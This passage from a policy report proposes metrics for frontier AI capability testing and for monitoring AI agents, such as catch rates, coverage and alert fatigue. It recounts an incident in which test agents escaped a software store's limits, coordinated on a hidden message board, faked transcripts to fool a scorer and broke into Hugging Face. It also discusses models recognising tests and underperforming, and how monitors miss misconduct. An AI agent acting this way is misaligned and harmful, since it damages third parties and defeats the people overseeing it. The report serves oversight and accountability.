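| Yearly test, three months' lag | 6% of the limit | 23% | 0.3% |
| Quarterly test, one month's lag | 46% | 67% | 21% |
| Monthly test, one week's lag | 79% | 89% | 62% |
| Fortnightly test, one week's lag | 88% | 93% | 77% |

With a limit of 60 hours, yearly tests would need a warning level of a little over 3 hours. Public models have already passed that level, so the warning would always be on and would be useless. Fortnightly tests allow a warning level of about 53 hours.

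The developer also needs time to respond. If new safeguards take a month to install, adding that month to the exponent lowers the quarterly warning from 46% to 38% of the limit. The warning should also allow for possible error in the score. Dividing by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 would lower the original quarterly warning to about 20%.

All these figures assume steady growth, but growth may be speeding up, so the last column of the table assumes a doubling time half as long. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on them. METR's work at Anthropic found scores rising about twice as steeply from October 2025.

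Growth also comes in steps. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases arrive roughly every 110 days. That is almost exactly the 3.6-month doubling time, so an average release doubles the time horizon. If testers examine only finished models, one release can score 85% of the limit and the next 170%, and fortnightly tests of the first would give no warning of the second. The 88% figure is safe only if the tests include checkpoints of the model still in training.

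### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that all developers should publish their models' perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and calculating it requires no tasks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal.

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −log p over text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values are better. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.80 means about 45%.

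On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities emerge in hacking and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing open problems one after another. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. The main argument for reporting loss is that a fall in it can signal new abilities that tests of specific skills, such as hacking, would miss.

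Pachocki wants developers to commit to limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to pass each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that the proposal doesn't specify a first limit or a date. Mint's *Explained* describes the weaknesses Pachocki listed: laboratories use different test texts, perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows how low it can go. It also doesn't measure gains from outside pretraining, such as those from teaching a model to reason step by step.

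The first weakness is partly fixable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's own test set, with OpenAI's permission, and got a figure of 0.819. The two companies' figures are comparable because both divide text into tokens the same way. Other companies would need a common test set and a unit that does not depend on tokens, such as bits per byte of text.

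Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's models. Kaplan compared their loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

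| OpenAI model | Loss in pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference in their abilities. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. A limit on loss alone would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, where faulty rewards can teach a model to cheat. Developers could also game the loss figure.

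Pachocki had conceded the main point, so the two disagree more about how much a limit on perplexity would achieve than about what perplexity measures. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open frontier (interval 35% to 75%). If this carries over to the leading laboratories, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. That would be a large effect for a limit on one number, though developers would put more effort into everything perplexity doesn't measure.

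Kaplan prefers to combine an ability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with embedded auditors verifying the numbers. However, a high score on the index does not show that a model can do an employee's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from inside Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead the index.

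In a regular report, loss would be most useful as a trigger for further testing. Engineers already calculate it throughout pretraining, before there is an assistant or agent to test. A new low should bring the full capability tests forward, but an unchanged loss should not postpone them, as o3 shows.

### Why a score can understate ability

A low score may mean only that the testers did not draw out what the model can do. The tools, instructions, time allowed and any extra training for the task all affect the result. GPT-4o and o3 are an extreme case. They have nearly the same loss, but further training raised the score on the index from 127 to 149. A thief with a copy of the weights could attempt some of that training. Refusals of dangerous requests also hide what a model can do, so METR and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, have examined versions with the refusals removed, as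 Charnock and colleagues note. An entry should therefore record how hard the testers tried, and ideally how much the score rose with each improvement in method. If the last improvement raised the score by a third, another would probably raise it further.

A test can also be too easy. Once a model solves nearly every task, a better model cannot score much higher, and the estimate of its time horizon depends on a few long tasks. After METR added longer tasks in January 2026, the upper end of its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, though METR still called the intervals very wide. When a model is near the ceiling of a test, the entry should give its time horizon as "at least" a certain number of hours.

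The third problem is that models recognise tests. OpenAI says that this skill improves with each generation, because stronger models notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke them. Realistic tests become outdated quickly, since the next generation can recognise as artificial a setting that the previous one accepted. Models can detect even the simulations that OpenAI builds from real anonymised conversations.

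Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen studied a test of whether models respect warnings. They compared six OpenAI models' results on it with the models' behaviour in similar situations in the company's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models wrote that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and in 5% to 24% of real ones. All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded in 61% of the attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 23% of those where they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions.

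The study measured behaviour rather than ability, and its test cases matched real ones only approximately, but its lesson also applies to capability tests. A model that works out a test's purpose may try to do what it thinks the tester wants, which in a test of dangerous abilities could mean doing badly on purpose. In Schoen and Nitishinskaya's study, the o3 test that penalised high scores gave the model a motive to do so, and misbehaviour on that test rose during training.

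Testers can compare scores from attempts where the model mentions being tested with scores from attempts where it does not. A gap suggests that the model performs differently when it recognises a test, though harder tasks may also prompt more of these remarks. Similar scores are only weak reassurance, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Perplexity is probably less affected by deliberate underperformance, since a base model that is only predicting text has little to gain from predicting badly.

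### Public dashboards

Several organisations publish test results on pages they update between reports. In May 2025 OpenAI opened a page of safety evaluations with scores for harmful content, attempts to get around safeguards, factual errors and conflicting instructions. All four concern behaviour, so they don't show how close a model is to a limit on hacking or biology. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which collects 17 evaluations, including how often agents exploit flaws in their scoring. The results ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. Gray Swan pays for the tests itself and keeps editorial control, which gives readers more reason to trust the numbers than if the developers had paid.

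METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* comes closest to a running record of AI capabilities. It describes its method and links to its code and data, and METR updates it periodically. But METR has limited staff, so results for a new model may be delayed or never appear. A dashboard for regulators would need to list every model due for testing, with the date of its last test, so that missing results are visible.

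METR's page also covers only public models. At Anthropic, METR's evaluators saw scores for three internal models that were better than any model the public could use.

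## What reports on AI agents at work would contain

Developers use unreleased models as agents inside their own companies, often before any outsider has tested them. A capability score suggests how much damage such an agent could do. A report on agents at work would need nine figures, covering what the agents did that week, how much of it a monitor read, and how quickly a person stepped in when something went wrong.

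| Figure | What it measures | What a reader needs beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of activity | Agent sessions, and the actions or hours in them | A split by kind of work |
| Coverage | Share of activity that a monitor reads | A list of what it leaves out |
| Catch rate | Share of the harmful acts a monitor reads that it flags | How testers measured it |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless activity that the monitor flags | The number of flags each reviewer gets in a day |
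| Flags reviewed | Share of flags that reach a person, and share of those the person examines in time | What the person decided |
| Time from act to review | Hours or minutes between the agent's act and a person reading about it | The slowest cases as well as the typical one |
| Permissions granted | What agents may read, change and connect to | Changes since the last report |
| Containment failures | Cases in which an agent got past a limit | Attempts that failed |
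| Open incidents | Problems that staff have not resolved | Their age, and who is responsible |

### How the figures multiply

A flag prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Suppose monitors read 95% of what agents do and flag 80% of the harmful acts they read. Software or junior staff then pass 90% of those flags on to someone with the authority to act, who reviews 70% of them in time to limit the damage. The share of harmful acts that the company handles in time is

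0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 0.48

| Stage | Harmful acts left, out of 1,000 | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor reads the act | 950 | 50 |
| The monitor flags it | 760 | 190 |
| The flag reaches the right person | 684 | 76 |
| That person reviews it in time | 479 | 205 |

A developer that published only its coverage would appear to be doing about twice as well as it is. Perfect coverage would raise the product from 48% to 50%, a monitor that missed nothing would raise it to 60%, and reviewing every flag in time would raise it to 68%. This developer should therefore probably hire reviewers for nights and weekends before it buys a better monitor.

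Each percentage has to be a share of the harmful acts remaining after the previous stage. If reviewers clear 70% of all flags in time but take longer over complicated ones, the figure for serious cases is lower. On the other hand, a harmful project with many steps gives a monitor many chances to catch it. If each of five acts had an independent 48% chance of being handled in time, the company would stop at least one of them 96% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because a blind spot that hides one act will usually hide the others.

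The deadline for reviewing an act "in time" also depends on how quickly the act can do harm. OpenAI is moving towards checking its most sensitive agents at least every 30 minutes. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and gives them another 30 to rule out a false alarm. If everyone meets those targets, staff will reach a decision at most about 90 minutes after the act. That is fast enough for a break-in that develops over a day, but an agent can delete a database in seconds, so someone would have to review and approve that act beforehand.

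The catch rate is the hardest of these figures to measure, as it is in training, but testers can estimate it by planting harmful acts. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes SHUSHCAST, a prototype test in which agents carry out a hidden side task alongside their assigned one. The test measures how often a monitor notices the side task and how well agents evade the monitor. The report should describe the planted acts and give the false-alarm rate at the same monitor setting, because a monitor that flags everything has a perfect catch rate.

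### Why coverage needs weighting by risk

*OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a monitor that read the full record of each session by OpenAI's internal coding agents and rated the severity of anything suspicious. In March 2026 the company reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored. Four months later, its models broke into another company's systems during internal hacking tests. OpenAI did not run the monitors that read model reasoning on those tests. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that this monitoring had concentrated on coding, not on research work such as training and testing.

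The 0.1% could be accurate and still say little about danger, because a plain percentage counts a session that fixes a spelling mistake the same as one that practises break-ins. A better measure weights each kind of work by how likely it is to produce a harmful act:

weighted coverage = Σ(w × n × c) / Σ(w × n)

For each kind of work, n is the number of sessions, c is the share that a monitor reads, and w is the risk of a session compared with an ordinary one. Suppose a developer runs 10 million sessions a week. Of these, 10,000 are hacking tests that no monitor reads, and the rest are ordinary coding sessions that are all monitored. Unweighted coverage is 99.9%. Weighted coverage is 91% if a hacking test is 100 times as risky as a coding session, and 50% if it is 1,000 times as risky. In the last case, the 48% in the earlier calculation falls to about 25%.

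A weight of 100 is reasonable. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked surrounding infrastructure during the same hacking tests. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software instead of researchers' bare set-up. The tests also directed the model to hack continuously, unlike ordinary coding work.

Any single set of weights is partly guesswork, and a developer could choose weights that make its coverage look better. The report should also give unweighted coverage for each kind of work, with separate figures for agents that run without safeguards, can change live software or can reach the internet. Hours or actions are a better unit than sessions because they account for the length of a session. OpenAI found that agents with larger allowances for reasoning were more likely to take part in the July misconduct.

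Reports also need to get the total amount of agent activity right. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that METR's researchers estimated OpenAI's monitors could cover only about 75% to 94% of internal agent activity for GPT-5.5 and stronger models. The March figure is consistent with this because it concerned coding agents, but a reader who had seen only that figure would have been badly misled about the rest of the activity. Outside testers have found gaps in the monitors of both companies they have examined, OpenAI and Anthropic.

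### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working break-in and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal store. Most ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

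Trouble with the store had begun weeks earlier, in May, when agents in training that lacked a file they needed left notes there asking other agents for it. The notes grew into a message board. On 26 May, agents used the store to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and some forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

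The agents kept the store so busy that it failed on 4 July. Responders then found the takeover, took the store offline, rebuilt it with tighter access and reported the flaw to its maker. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

By 8 July agents had reached the internet again through the rebuilt store and set up a new message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as set. Among the 898 tasks there were 198 that no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to calculate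 the flag for any task, which would have been enough to pass. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work to see how they got the flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

The search led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. The next day agents got into the company's live systems. About 700 agents took part, many after acknowledging in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. In less than 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out, they had downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions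 over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Meanwhile, agents went on to attack OpenAI's research systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. Staff connected the two cases the next day, about nine days after the first intrusion, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

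By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July they found another copy still in use. A report should therefore list an incident as open until someone has checked that the fix worked.

Missing monitors explain only part of this. Conventional security tools raised two alerts before the break-in, and people investigated both within about a day. In the June case the reviewers reached the wrong decision, and the product of coverage, catch rate and review times doesn't account for that kind of error. A report should include what reviewers decided and whether they later changed their minds.

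Using figures that OpenAI's staff already had, a report on 7 July could have listed an administrator-level takeover of the software store under containment failures. Under permissions, it would have shown hacking agents with safeguards off and continued access to that store. It would also have shown that reasoning monitors covered none of those tests. An outsider reading these entries together would probably have asked why the tests were restarting after two days. This is easier to see in hindsight, and a developer whose staff thought the message board unimportant might have left it out. But a fixed form would at least have required someone to list the entries together.

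### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine how the agents had behaved. The plan was for two days on site, but the investigators found gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice. They spent six days there in total between 29 July and 16 August.

They began with about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had accessed the message board. After removing overlaps, they had about 1,300. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in their transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the activity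 on the board. The rest was missing partly because some agents' machines had reset and lost recent history. With a sample of 100, the true share could be several points higher or lower.

The transcripts did not record when each action took place. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times in the period available, so the investigators built a method for estimating them and checked it against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A developer can calculate how long an action took to be reviewed only if it recorded when the action happened. Recording the time while the agent is working is easier than reconstructing it later.

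Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 a transcript. The computing alone cost about as much as the lightest kind of audit in Brundage and colleagues' estimate. The AI analysts once overlooked a large part of the data and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and described a plainly deceptive act without calling it deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

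OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' conduct from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's response and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away, and OpenAI could redact unpublished information. They stated that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Outsiders therefore have independent evidence about what the agents did and why, but only OpenAI's account of why no monitor stopped them, which is what the nine figures mostly concern.

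### OpenAI's monitoring since July

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out the company's rebuilt system. It has four layers, which spend little computing power on most activity and more on whatever looks suspicious. Diario TI describes them in order:

- Probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little.
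- A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools, with the same context that the agent had.
- If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads the whole history and can run code to reconstruct events. One version looks for security problems that need a response, another for misconduct worth studying.
- For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

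The network logs are valuable because an agent may be able to falsify its own transcript. In July, some agents learned to make their transcripts show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts altered this way, all apparently in small trials meant to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts the investigators received. A separate record of network traffic could settle such a disagreement.

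The system now covers every reinforcement learning training run, evaluation and environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers all internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent, and most work by other models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. A regulator should ask for a breakdown by risk of the covered and uncovered work by those other models.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes passed as harmless, because it is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. The sample also makes it possible to estimate the share of harmful sessions that the probes catch. If the probes flag 400 harmful sessions in a month and the reviewer finds 5 more in the sample, the probes probably missed about 100, since the sample is a twentieth of the unflagged activity. Their catch rate would then be 400 out of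 500, or 80%. Because the estimate rests on only 5 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 92%. The estimate also leaves out any harmful session that both the probes and the reviewer would miss.

This method does not work for the most advanced reinforcement learning runs or internal Codex traffic because, according to NDTV Profit, both skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. The catch rate for these has to come from other sources, such as the recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of internal traffic that OpenAI also uses to test the system.

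OpenAI is also changing how it responds to alerts. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and the company is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers. It is also defining which kinds of behaviour must be escalated and who may decide to pause work. These rules address the June failure more directly than any monitor could, because staff had the alert then and judged that the test could continue. In September, a person was reading an alert about another escape within 18 minutes, while the run was still going, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Since a review does not itself stop a run, reports should give both the time from act to review and the time from act to stop.

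A monitor that reads one action at a time can miss problems that build up slowly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Testing before this use had not revealed some of the model's failures. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access. A weekly report would list the pause under open incidents and note which tests had missed the problem.

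### Reading the model's reasoning

Much of this depends on access to a model's private reasoning, often called its chain of thought. METR found that access to this reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%. In the example at the start, if the rate fell back to 52%, the share of harmful acts handled in time would drop from 48% to 31%. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitors did far worse when they saw only a model's actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning made misconduct easier to detect.

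The July agents illustrate why. They worked hard to disguise their actions but wrote openly in their reasoning about faking evidence. Several seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read it.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI paper behind these measurements, warns that this openness may be fragile under different training methods or data, or as models grow. One threat is training that grades the reasoning itself, as Anthropic's did by accident. Agents may also learn from public descriptions that someone reads their reasoning. There are already signs of decline. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's safety documentation, concludes that the model is hard to monitor and that this will make OpenAI's monitoring less effective.

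The best evidence on the other side comes from a study by researchers at OpenAI and three universities, which tested whether models can control their reasoning on request. For example, the researchers might ask a model to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking did this kind of task successfully in 0.3% of cases when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Most of the models tested stayed below 10%, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 36.1%. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the rate by at most four percentage points, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made models worse at controlling their reasoning.

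This is reassuring about models that would have to hide their thoughts deliberately. It is weaker evidence about a model that training has shaped to leave certain thoughts out, since that model can omit them without effort. The study also dates from March 2026, before GPT-6 Astra. A report on agents should therefore give the catch rate on the same planted acts with and without access to the reasoning. If the first rate fell towards the second over several months, the reasoning would be losing its value as evidence, and the developer would need to compensate with tighter permissions. OpenAI says it already evaluates how easy its models are to monitor, during training and before release.

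### Agents that customers run

Reports on customers' agents would contain less. When a company uses a developer's model to run its own agent, the developer usually sees the text going into and out of the model. It may not see what the customer's tools did with a command, what permissions the customer granted or whether a person approved the result. A customer can also divide a task between models from several developers, so that no developer sees the whole task. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see what others do with the model on their own machines.

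Privacy limits what the developer can see. Customers' agents handle medical records, legal files and trade secrets, and some businesses buy access on terms under which the developer keeps no copy of the text. If monitors cannot read a third of customers' traffic, the developer can detect at most two thirds of the harmful acts from its own records, assuming such acts are as common in the unread third as in the rest. They may well be more common there, because a customer with something to hide has a reason to choose those terms.

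OpenAI says it now monitors its most advanced models in most external settings and in all internal uses that involve tools. A report should give the share of customers' traffic that software checks in real time, the share that the company keeps for later checks, and the share that the company cannot read.

Some checks can run on the customer's side. In Codex's auto-review mode, a second model examines any action that needs extra permissions before it happens, and can block it or ask the user. OpenAI found in early experiments that this would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July sessions it tested. A developer could publish how often such a check blocks an action, and how often users overrule it, without publishing anything a customer wrote. Small categories would still need care, since a count of three blocked actions at hospitals in one state might identify the hospital.

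Users' reactions are another source. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to analyse users' responses to a model and find misconduct that nobody had thought to test for. This method suits problems that users notice, such as a false claim to have finished a job, but users will not complain about an agent that quietly harms someone else while doing what they want.

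In that case the first warning may come from the victim. Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, even though they were running on OpenAI's own systems, where OpenAI could have read everything they wrote. Tracing a customer's agent would be harder. Reports on customers' use should therefore include the number of complaints developers receive from outsiders and the time it took to identify and stop the agent.

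## How to set alarms and how many will be false

Most figures in a report on agents depend on which sessions the monitor flags. A monitor typically gives each session a suspicion score and flags it if the score passes a chosen threshold. A low threshold catches more harmful acts but flags many more harmless ones. When harm is rare, most flags will be false at almost any practical threshold, and this determines how many reviewers a developer needs, what it should plot and how it should test for change.

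### A million sessions a day

A hypothetical developer's agents run a million sessions a day, and one in 100,000 of them is harmful. Its monitor catches 80% of harmful sessions, the average rate METR measured for monitors that can read a model's reasoning, and falsely flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

Ten sessions a day are harmful, and the monitor flags 8 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,990. Reviewers therefore receive about 1,008 flags a day, of which fewer than 1% are real. At five minutes each, the flags take 84 hours a day to read, which is full-time work for more than ten people, weekends included. In general:

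share of flags that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of sessions that are harmful, c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny f produces more false flags than real ones. The table holds c at 80%, although raising the threshold on the same monitor would lower c.

| False-alarm rate | Flags a day | Share that are real | Hours of review a day |
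|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,008 | 0.08% | 834 |
| 0.1% | 1,008 | 0.8% | 84 |
| 0.01% | 108 | 7% | 9 |
| 0.001% | 18 | 44% | 1.5 |

Computer security teams have had this problem for decades. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, trace the argument to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 work on intrusion detection and still count the problem among the main causes of alert overload. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured it at an American supercomputing centre. Over four years, the centre's network monitoring raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were linked to a successful attack. At five minutes an alert, checking even 24,000 would take 2,000 hours of work, and the security team had nine members, though from 2020 the centre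 handled some alerts automatically.

About half of those alerts were "benign triggers", where the rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. A more accurate detector would not remove these, because the reviewer needs to know the context. Similarly, an agent that deletes a thousand files may be doing what its user asked. Despite the volume of alerts, reviewers could not have detected 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period from the network alerts.

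*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, and none of the highest severity, in tens of millions of agent runs over five months. That is at most about one alert per 20,000 runs, a twentieth of the invented developer's rate. But a monitor can raise few alerts because it is accurate or because it misses risky conduct, and we can't tell which without its catch rate at the same setting.

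Layers of monitoring, such as OpenAI's, reduce this load. Suppose a second model reads the 1,008 flags and passes on 95% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones. People receive about 28 flags a day, more than a quarter of them real, and need a little over two hours to read them. The overall catch rate falls only from 80% to 76%. The 2% may be optimistic, because the second model is more likely to wrongly flag a session that the first one wrongly flagged than an average session. The developer should measure the rate on actual flags.

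### What constant false alarms do to reviewers

Hospitals have some of the best measurements of alarm overload. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms that nurse researchers checked, 88.8% were false. Even among 168 true alarms for one dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

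Staff who hear alarms all day stop responding. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a fatal cardiac arrest. Nobody on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) asked 52 volunteers, mostly recruited through a university's computing courses and mailing lists, to sort suspicious logins into real attacks and false alarms. The group that saw 86% false alarms took 40% longer than the group that saw 50%. Typically, only 33% of the alarms they escalated were real attacks, compared with 80% in the other group. The share of real attacks caught did not differ significantly between the groups.

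The base rate again explains much of the fall to 33%. The first group's figures imply that a typical participant passed on about a fifth of the false alarms. If the second group had judged alarms the same way, its mix of true and false alarms would have given about 40%, so only a small part of the fall comes from worse judgement. Participants in both groups sorted about three quarters of the alarms correctly. The extra time is more worrying, because slow reviewers build up a backlog.

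The experiment lasted an hour, so it could not measure the effects of months of boredom. Its highest share of false alarms was also lower than the invented developer's, which is more than 99%. The paper cites an earlier study of fraudulent emails in which people did miss more attacks, but only when 99% of the alarms were false.

Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts also write blanket rules to silence whole classes of alert, skim by severity and trust the tool's own severity scores, which leaves blind spots that a skilled attacker can use. These rules accumulate and persist, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026). In *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, Fuchs (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which two thirds of security teams could not keep pace, and says that nearly half of all alerts in many organisations go uninvestigated.

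*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that alert rules caused much more work if they did not limit repeated alerts or did not separate successful attacks from failed ones. A security centre that applied such design principles reduced its workload and kept its coverage. A developer could likewise merge the flags from a single session and use a separate queue for actions that a control blocked.

The threshold should also depend on how many flags people can read. If the invented developer has 21 hours of reviewers' time a day, enough to read about 250 flags, it could raise the threshold until the monitor produces that many, or keep the threshold and have people read a random quarter of the flags. Reading a random sample keeps the estimate of harm unbiased but leaves three quarters of the real flags without a response. A developer would probably have people read the highest-scoring flags first and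 set aside some hours for a random sample of the rest.

### What a dashboard should plot

The obvious number to plot is the daily count of flags, because it needs no human work. Unfortunately, it says almost nothing about harm. Suppose the harmful rate doubles to two in 100,000, so that real flags rise from 8 a day to 16. Counts of independent events vary by about the square root of their average, so a normal day's total of 1,008 varies by about 32, and an extra 8 is invisible. Over n days the surplus grows to 8n, while the random variation grows only to √(1,008n). The surplus reaches three standard deviations, a common threshold for an alarm, when:

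8n = 3 × √(1,008n), so n ≈ 140 days

Even this assumes that the false-alarm rate stays almost perfectly constant for nearly five months. A drift from 0.100% to 0.101% would add 10 flags a day, more than the doubling of harm does.

If reviewers read every flag and the dashboard plots only those they confirm, the normal count is 8 a day. The condition becomes 8n = 3 × √(8n), which gives n = 9/8, so the doubling shows up in a day or two. If reviewers read a random quarter of the flags, they do a quarter of the work and normally confirm 2 a day, and the doubling takes four or five days to show.

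If reviewers recognise 85% of real flags and wrongly confirm 5% of false ones, they will confirm about 57 flags a day, of which 50 are false. Detecting the doubling then takes about 11 days. A second, more careful reading of those 57 would remove most of the errors with a few hours' extra work.

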